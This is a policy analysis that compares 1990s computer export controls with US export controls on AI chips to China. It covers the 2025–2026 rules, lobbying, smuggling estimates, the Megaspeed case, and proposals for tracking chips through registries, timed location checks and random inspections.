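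Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sale to a communist country needed approval. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) calls the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations" because hostile countries rarely managed to secretly obtain and use powerful Western computers. But the National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that the export controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. Governments accepted that cost as long as they agreed on who the enemy was.

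Computer controls were also fairly easy to run while few supercomputers existed and American companies made almost all of them. When Japan became a second supplier, the American and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales to other countries. Personal computers were much harder to control, because manufacturers all over the world sold them by the million, through more distributors than anyone could monitor. CoCom dissolved in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it, no member can block another's sale.

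### How quickly the limits rose

American officials measured a computer's peak speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, report that the United States loosened its limits in 1993 without Japan's agreement. It wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS under their joint arrangement, but Japan protested and would accept only 1,500. In this case the ally wanted the stricter limit, although exporters often warn that allies will undercut American controls.

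In January 1996 the Clinton administration divided countries into four tiers for computer exports, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. American companies could sell any computer to Western Europe or Japan without a licence, and computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to much of Asia, Africa and Latin America. For China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit without a licence was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. Sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea were practically impossible.

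The table follows the limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia, using the dates that McLoughlin and Fergusson give for each announcement.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last increase took effect in March 2002. The limit had risen 27-fold in six years, staying at 7,000 for the first three and a half and then doubling about every six months. Goodman and colleagues had described the cause in 1995, when they wrote that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure became intense, which left outdated limits in force. Goodman and colleagues recommended annual reviews.

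The final increase reportedly came about because of one product, Intel's new Itanium processor. It ran at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them reached 190,000, which became the new limit. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed a licence for export to China in 1996.

### Why the limits gave way

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on computers make sense only under three conditions. Some important military problems must require powerful computers, hostile countries must have the skills to work on those problems, and governments must be able to control the computers. A sensible limit then lies between two levels:

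- The lower bound is the speed below which governments cannot realistically control computers.
- The upper bound is the lowest speed above the lower bound that important military work requires.

In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks required at least about 7,000, and a group of tasks for forces in the field, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, required at least about 10,000. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. By then, governments would no longer be able to control the computers needed for either group of tasks. A limit would be useful only if other important tasks needed even faster computers, and many did not. For example, engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its day, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer.

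The study strongly influenced the 1996 limits, but GAO found its evidence weak. The study gave no data to show that computers had become uncontrollable and never estimated what controlling them would cost. It put the number of units at which a product becomes hard to track somewhere between 200 and several thousand. GAO also found that the companies selling powerful computers abroad were mostly subsidiaries of American companies, which had to obey American rules. It concluded that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

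GAO's finding contradicts exporters' warning that customers who were refused would buy elsewhere, which was mostly untrue in 1998. The Commerce Department replied that foreign competition was an outdated test because American computers were spreading around the world. A computer sold openly in Germany could end up in Russia, regardless of who had made it.

A limit on single machines also did not stop buyers from linking many cheap computers into a cluster. In 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were doing this. Three studies in 2000 and 2001, including one by GAO, recommended that the government stop using MTOPS. Judging by GAO's earlier criticism, the government could have kept stricter limits in 1996, but clustering would probably have made them ineffective within a few years.

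Lost sales in the restricted countries seem too small to explain the change on their own. Even in 2004, when most of the limits were gone, China bought $780 million of American computers and components, about 3% of the industry's exports. Companies probably cared more about future sales there and about the nuisance of licensing ordinary products.

### A tightening that did not last

In the late 1990s Congress tried to reverse the loosening of export controls. According to GAO, 17 computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. Congress therefore used the defence act for 1998 to make exporters notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to China, Russia and similar countries.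 Several departments had ten days to object, and officials had to visit each machine after delivery.

The act let the president raise the 2,000-MTOPS level after explaining his reasons to Congress, and President Clinton soon raised it. Officials fell behind on the visits, and in January 2002 they still had about 700 to make, some of them to computers too slow to need a licence any longer. Clinton had recommended repealing the requirements a year earlier. Congress kept them after a 217 to 207 House vote in 2003, but by then they applied to far fewer machines.

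### How AI chips differ from those computers

AI chips are harder to control than the computers of 1995 by some of the measures Goodman and colleagues used. They thought a few thousand units could be too many to track, and Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024. The chips are also smaller than supercomputers, and buyers routinely link them by the thousand. But they come from a few factories and most buyers are large companies, which makes the chips easier to control.

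The biggest difference so far is that ordinary products have not exceeded the limit. BIS has kept the threshold at 4,800 TPP since 2022, although a B200's TPP is now more than seven times that. Very few people need a B200 at home or in an office, so a licence requirement for such chips affects far fewer customers than one for desktop computers would.

High-end gaming cards already overlap somewhat with controlled chips. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) lists it among the products that BIS presumes it will refuse to license for China. If mid-priced cards also pass the limit of 4,800, BIS will have to license a mass-market product, exempt gaming cards or raise the limit, much as its predecessors did in the 1990s.

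The military need for computing power has also changed. Designing a particular aircraft took a roughly fixed amount of computing, so eventually a cheap machine could do it. The largest AI training runs keep growing, so the 1995 study's upper bound keeps rising for anyone who wants to be at the frontier, though it falls every year for any one dangerous capability. Export limits could therefore still help slow a rival's best models long after they have stopped preventing a specific harm.

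### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also sorted countries into tiers, but it limited the total computing power a country could buy.

| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | No cap |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland and the Gulf states | A national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 |
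| 3 | Macau and the countries in Group D:5, including China | Presumption of denial |

The cap for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Two kinds of purchase did not count towards it. Under an exception for small orders, a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies that met security standards could also apply for a separate allowance, which would have reached about 320,000 H100s per company in each country by the end of 2027.

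American and allied cloud companies could qualify to build data centres in second-tier countries without a licence for each shipment. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any single second-tier country. The rule counted total computing power, so a country could not have avoided the cap by linking many smaller chips, as buyers had done with computers in the 1990s.

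On 13 May 2025, 48 hours before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and called the requirements "burdensome", according to Kharon, a firm that analyses sanctions and trade risks. GAO, Congress's auditor, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

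BIS had trouble agreeing on a replacement. It sent one to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not formally repeal the old rule until its November 2026 rule on rented chips, eighteen months after it had stopped enforcement. It kept parts of the old rule, including one that, according to Morrison Foerster, extends the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to destinations worldwide.

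The caps were repealed before they blocked any sales, so their repeal is weak evidence that commercial pressure weakens controls already in use. It is better evidence that governments will struggle to introduce controls on sales to friendly countries. Chip companies and many of those countries objected to the caps, and the new president had no attachment to his predecessor's plan.

### The ban on the H20 and its reversal

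The H20 is a clearer case of retreat. Nvidia had designed the chip to be legal to sell in China, but in April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a licence, which in practice stopped sales. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that licences would be granted. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role in the rise of PRC AI companies like DeepSeek", as Wccftech reported. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

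The ban had lasted about three months. Nvidia had lobbied hard against it and lost billions of dollars on unsold stock, so commercial pressure probably contributed to the reversal. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the decision to the deal under which China resumed exports of rare earth magnets. It is hard to say how much pressure from Nvidia and pressure from China each mattered.

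### The terms for selling H200s to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's TPP, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule that moved such chips to case-by-case review. It attached several conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may total no more than 50% of the shipments of that product to customers in the United States.
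- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment on American soil to confirm the chips' performance.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network.
- The applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The rule applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a re-export from another country, or a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia.

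The volume condition limits Nvidia's sales in China according to how many of the same chip it ships to American customers. If it has shipped a million H200s to customers in the United States, it can ship up to 500,000 to China. As American buyers move to Blackwell and Rubin chips, total American shipments of the H200 will stop growing, and so will the Chinese allowance. BIS could renew the allowance only by allowing a newer chip.

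The conditions also let BIS learn how many chips each buyer wants, which companies will use them remotely and what a laboratory measured. A ban would not provide this information, and a Chinese company that smuggles in the same chips does not report it.

Lawmakers from both parties were uneasy about a new rule allowing sales of Nvidia's H200. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia sold its chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

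### What the government collects

Accounts differ on what the government collects from the sales. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* describes a payment of up to 25% of revenue, while Mills describes a 25% duty, which the president proclaimed the day before the January rule took effect. Both can be roughly right. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they have to enter the United States for testing before going to China, so the government can charge an import duty. The arrangement probably exists because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

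The duty on an H200 worth $25,000 would be $6,250, or $625 million on 100,000 of them. The government now earns money from sales that it also restricts for security reasons, and critics fear that this will make officials more willing to approve them. But even the duty on 879,000 such chips would come to about $5.5 billion, roughly 0.1% of what the federal government collects in a year. The money is probably a weaker reason to approve sales than Nvidia's lobbying or a trade deal with China.

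### Approvals and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licence records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The US military lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies.

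China had about 10% of the 15 million H100-equivalents sold by early 2026, or roughly 1.5 million. If all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s and had reached China, they would have increased that stock by more than half.

Very few of the approved chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The first limited deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but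 most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

China's own import restrictions were the main obstacle to deliveries, so the approvals are better evidence of how far American officials were willing to loosen the controls. If China eased its restrictions, hundreds of thousands of chips could be shipped under licences that BIS has already granted, unless BIS or Congress cancelled those licences first.

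### Lobbying over two defence bills

In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks championed. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia lobbied against it, arguing that American customers were not short of chips and that the act would restrict competition worldwide. Microsoft, a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, supported it.

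Congressional negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act in early December 2025, and within days President Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Nvidia had wanted both outcomes. But BIS's January rule adopted part of the act by requiring exporters to certify that their Chinese sales will not delay any American customer's order. The act would have written a similar priority for American buyers into law, whereas BIS can change its rule without Congress.

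Legislators also kept pushing for controls. On 19 December, Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review chip sales to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 a month later, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). In March, the committee voted 42 to 0 for a bill on tracking chips, Roll Call reports.

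Nvidia and AMD therefore had to fight again over the next defence bill. In September 2026 they asked the White House and senior Commerce Department officials to get the chip measures removed or softened, according to Mills, who relies on Politico's reporting. The big AI companies' trade groups mostly opposed the measures, but Anthropic was an exception.

This time the lobbying was less successful. The text of 8 December kept the chip measures but shortened the ban on Blackwell sales. The companies may have won that concession, but no public record shows it.

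The industry had more success with officials than with legislators in both years. A chief executive can meet the president and obtain a licence or a change of policy within weeks, as Nvidia did with the H20. Keeping a popular measure out of a defence bill is harder because a company has to persuade many legislators who gain nothing from its sales and can win votes by opposing those sales.

### Whether the controls are lapsing

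In the 1990s American officials loosened export controls on computers by ending the licence requirement for one group of machines after another. BIS's predecessor issued 395 licences for powerful computers in the 1995 financial year and only 42 in 1997, mainly because fewer sales needed one. Since 2025 BIS has approved sales that it would once have refused, but exporters must still apply for a licence, so it can become stricter again without a new law. BIS expected the January 2026 rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

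BIS has nevertheless quickly raised the performance level of the chips it will consider licensing for China. In October 2022, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 could fall under the presumption of denial. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review up to 21,000, 4.4 times as high. At that pace the level doubles about every 18 months, not much slower than the average for the computer limits between 1996 and 2002. If BIS keeps raising it as newer chips appear, exporters will always be able to apply to sell China chips a generation or so behind the best. The effectiveness of the controls would then depend on how much that lag matters.

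The tightening of November 2026 went beyond the controls of 2023 but was still much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule. "Return wider" therefore describes American policy towards China fairly well, but not policy towards other countries, where the most ambitious control was dropped before it took effect.

In 1997, Congress tightened export controls on computers after American machines had turned up in Russian and Chinese military laboratories, but within five years presidents had raised the limits 27-fold. The chip measures of late 2026 similarly gained support from the Megaspeed scandal, and legislators may lose interest once it fades. Chip controls have existed for only four years, which is too short a time to rule this out.

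Export controls on computers survived decades of lost sales while governments agreed on the threat and the restricted machines were rare. Governments relaxed them when that agreement ended and ordinary computers became as fast as restricted ones. Lobbying influenced when officials raised the performance limits and by how much, but lobbyists would have had a much weaker case without those changes. In the case of AI chips, lobbying has so far mostly won Nvidia permission to sell its older chips in China. The two cases suggest that the chip controls would be much more likely to lapse if large numbers of gaming cards exceeded the performance limit, or if Chinese factories could supply comparable chips in quantity.

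## Whether chips can be followed after they are sold

Large numbers of AI chips have reached China despite American controls, and nobody knows how many because there is no shared record. A registry, technical location checks and physical inspections could each supply part of the missing information, but each depends heavily on the others.

### How many chips have reached China

Smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper said the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40%.

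Nobody could count the chips directly, so Grunewald and Fist estimated how many sellers there were and how much each one sold. Journalists had reported about 70 sellers openly advertising banned Nvidia chips in China, and Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search of online marketplaces. Reported sales suggested that each seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. At those rates, 70 sellers would sell between 14,000 and 840,000 chips a year, which largely explains why the estimate is so wide. Grunewald and Fist also modelled purchases by larger companies outside China and combined the two estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from each range many times and records the totals.

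A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers smuggling up to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two calculations:

- The first adds up the chips in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then allows for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected.
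- The second counts sellers inside China and multiplies by their sales, much as Grunewald and Fist did.

Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Grunewald and Fist's estimate of about 140,000. The similarity is only weak confirmation, because Epoch AI borrowed some of the earlier paper's assumptions about sellers. Epoch AI's other calculation depends on the share of smuggling that is discovered. It guesses about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from 10 to 80%.

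Two cases, involving Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, account for about 89% of the H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the Supermicro case, the larger of the two, American prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China. Most of the allegations on the list remain unproven in court.

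Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips equals the 290,000 H100s that a developer would need to complete a training run of 10^27 operations in 100 days. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, but their absence would still leave any registry substantially incomplete.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore, founded in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and much of the suspicion about the company concerns the other 50,000.

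The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published the official chronology in a joint statement on 16 November. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

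US authorities suspect Megaspeed of helping to move Nvidia's chips to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The 50,000 missing chips are consistent with that suspicion but do not prove it, since some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Singapore's police had found no offence by mid-November, though they were still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

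*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia's chips after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. If this is right, a chip designer cannot reliably cut off a customer on its own, because server makers and distributors also sell its chips.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when the press reported a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, on 23 November. He testified to the Senate Banking Committee as chief executive on 3 December. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips to China. But in his written testimony,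 *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China."

The government's conduct is also in dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) summarises press reports that the investigation stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. The Commerce and Justice departments wrote that they were correcting inaccurate reports but did not mention this alleged pause.

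Outsiders can compare only two totals, 136,000 and 86,000, and cannot tell which chips make up the difference. A list of serial numbers would let an investigator ask Megaspeed to account for each chip.

### What a registry would need

A chip registry could work like a land registry or a country's records of cars:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and records its first owner.
2. Whenever a chip changes hands or moves to another site, the parties report the transfer.
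3. Owners report chips that break, with evidence, so that the list does not fill up with dead ones.
4. Auditors compare the entries with the chips actually on site.

A chip's identity has to be hard to copy. Printed serial numbers are easy to copy, but designers can store a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might extract such a key. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of the chips in small tests, but a registry would need a method that works on millions, including chips that have aged or run hot for years.

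Grunewald and Fist propose a simpler version that BIS could start under its existing powers. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled items would report it to BIS within a month if the move or sale involved a foreign place or company. A distributor in Malaysia that failed to report would violate American export law, and BIS could cut off its supply. They expect the cost to be minor because large sellers probably track this information already.

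This would be a record of exports, so it would leave out sales between American companies. It would also leave out small transactions. At present an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation, and Grunewald and Fist argue that this encourages companies to do the minimum checking and learn little else about where their chips end up. A duty to report the next owner would make it harder for exporters to avoid learning where their chips go.

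A registry cannot detect a false entry by itself. If the owner of a thousand chips in Kuala Lumpur sends them elsewhere without reporting it, the registry will still list them in Kuala Lumpur until somebody checks.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification checks where a chip is without sending anyone to look. The most widely discussed method times a message to the chip and back. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* discusses it under the name delay-based location verification:

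1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.
4. The measured time gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and each message has to go both ways:

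Greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away (200 × 4 ÷ 2). A radio link can carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector would treat the limit as 600 km. The owner cannot prepare the reply in advance because nobody can sign the random number before it arrives.

Suppose a landmark is in Singapore, almost 2,000 km from the nearest part of China, the island of Hainan. Any reply within 12 milliseconds would rule out China even at the faster speed, and a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, should easily be able to reply in that time. The test would be much harder to pass in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, because a reply would have to come back to a landmark in the city in roughly a millisecond. Landmarks must therefore be densest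 near China, and the method may never distinguish Shenzhen from Hong Kong with confidence.

A fast reply proves that the device holding the key is within the calculated distance. It does not identify the building or show that the chip is at its registered address. If someone has extracted the key from the chip, the reply shows only that the key is within that distance, and the chip could be elsewhere.

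A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be far away or the traffic may have taken an indirect route or waited at a busy router. Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the method is better at confirming that a chip is where its owner claims than at proving that it is somewhere else. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

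A smuggled chip will probably not respond, but neither will one that is broken, switched off or disconnected from the internet for security. Suppose a system covers 100,000 chips and 1% of the legitimately held ones fail to respond in a given month. If smugglers have taken 2,000 chips, the system will flag those and about 980 legitimate ones, so about two in three alarms will be real. If they have taken only 100, it will still flag about 1,000 legitimate chips, and fewer than one alarm in ten will be real. Investigators could do better by looking at patterns, since a whole cluster that stops responding in the same week is more suspicious than one chip in each of a thousand servers.

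Location checks depend on a registry. If a chip does not respond to a check, officials need a record of who last owned it and where it should be, so that they know whom to ask.

CSET judges timing checks, which it calls ping-based verification, and physical inspections to be the most feasible methods. It considers timing checks more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in, and cheaper than sending inspectors as the number of chips grows. CSET wants one body, such as BIS or the chip designer, to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands. A certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET concludes that the system would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks its shortcomings are significant and that policymakers have paid them too little attention.

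Location checks do not identify a chip's user. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and what they do with it. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet will pass every location test, which is why BIS needed its November 2026 rule on remote access. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, objects more broadly that location tracking does not match how companies build, deploy and move chips.

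### What a random inspection can find

Random sampling, which Shavit proposed for catching forbidden training runs, can also reveal missing chips. If a share d of the listed chips has gone and the inspector picks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

P = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If 2% of the chips on a list are missing, a randomly chosen chip has a 98% chance of being present. The chance that 150 randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so an inspector who checks 150 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The size of the list hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so checking 150 chips works about as well for a list of a million as for a list of 10,000.

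| Share of chips missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a loss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all of Megaspeed's 50,000 uncounted GPUs were missing, that would be 37% of its known imports, and an inspector with a full list would probably find one missing by checking only seven chips at random. It would be harder to obtain the list and to establish whether an absent chip has an innocent explanation.

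The formula gives the chance of detecting that any chips are missing, but estimating how many are missing is much harder. If an inspector checks 150 chips and finds three missing, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 0.4% to 5.7%. For an owner with 100,000 chips, that is about 400 to 5,700 missing chips.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector chooses chips at random from a complete list and can recognise each one, and that the owner has no time to prepare. Grunewald and Fist consider occasional manual checks insufficient because smugglers can deceive the inspectors.

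Random sampling could also require a lot of travel. Checking 150 chips drawn from all of Malaysia's data centres could take inspectors to dozens of sites, so they would prefer to visit a few sites and check many chips at each. But they would then probably miss losses concentrated in a few places. If just one of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects had lost its chips, inspectors who visited ten at random would have about a 9% chance of including it, however many chips they checked at each. Location checks would help most here, because they could help inspectors choose which sites to visit.

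### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would legally require chip tracking. Grunewald and Fist describe that version as requiring location verification on restricted AI chips within six months. Exporters would have had to tell BIS if location checks no longer showed that a chip was outside the forbidden countries.

The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), sets a slower schedule and more flexible requirements. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum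 extent practicable" and using techniques feasible at the time.

The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, built-in hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option. The act could therefore lead to a worldwide system of timed replies or to little more than signed attestations, depending on who runs the department.

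Rehman, a blogger, objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who can predict an inspection can prepare for it. The one-year period is also long in a market where sales of computing power double every nine months, though the Commerce Department could act before the year is up.

The defence bill's new text of 8 December 2026 includes a chip-tracking measure, the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). If Congress passes the bill by the March 2027 deadline and the president signs it that month, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the tracking requirement.

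The March text covers chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries. Like other export rules, it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which has about 72% of the compute sold since 2022. Even if everyone complied, it would account for little more than a quarter of the world's chips, and it would still miss those made in China.

Industry and legislators disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. His claim is plausible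 because Nvidia had a product by then that did something similar.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, unlike general cloud providers such as Amazon, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported a narrower requirement that cloud providers in Southeast Asia join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

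Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025, mainly as a service for data-centre managers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the software as free, open-source and able to show where a company's chips are around the world, monitor their health and use cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them. Customers may want these functions anyway, which makes the tracking easier to accept.

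The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is less than 4% of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in 2024 alone. The new requirement will raise the number, but it leaves out American companies and, as announced, foreign customers that are not neoclouds, such as universities and government agencies.

Nvidia is also checking on its own customers, the kind of conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid. The company loses a buyer if it reports one, and it can change the programme once political attention fades. But it knows its chips better than any government agency, and it can make customers cooperate by controlling their future supply. Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

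Some affected firms seem willing to accept tracking in return for chips. Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American server company that opened a hub in Malaysia. He complained to Martin that properly vetted customers now faced another layer of compliance and that the new rules risked "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. Although he is only one seller, his answer is some evidence against the industry's warning that visible tracking will drive buyers away, at least while the alternative is waiting for chips.

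### Hidden access

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's statement that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator did not name the experts in that statement.

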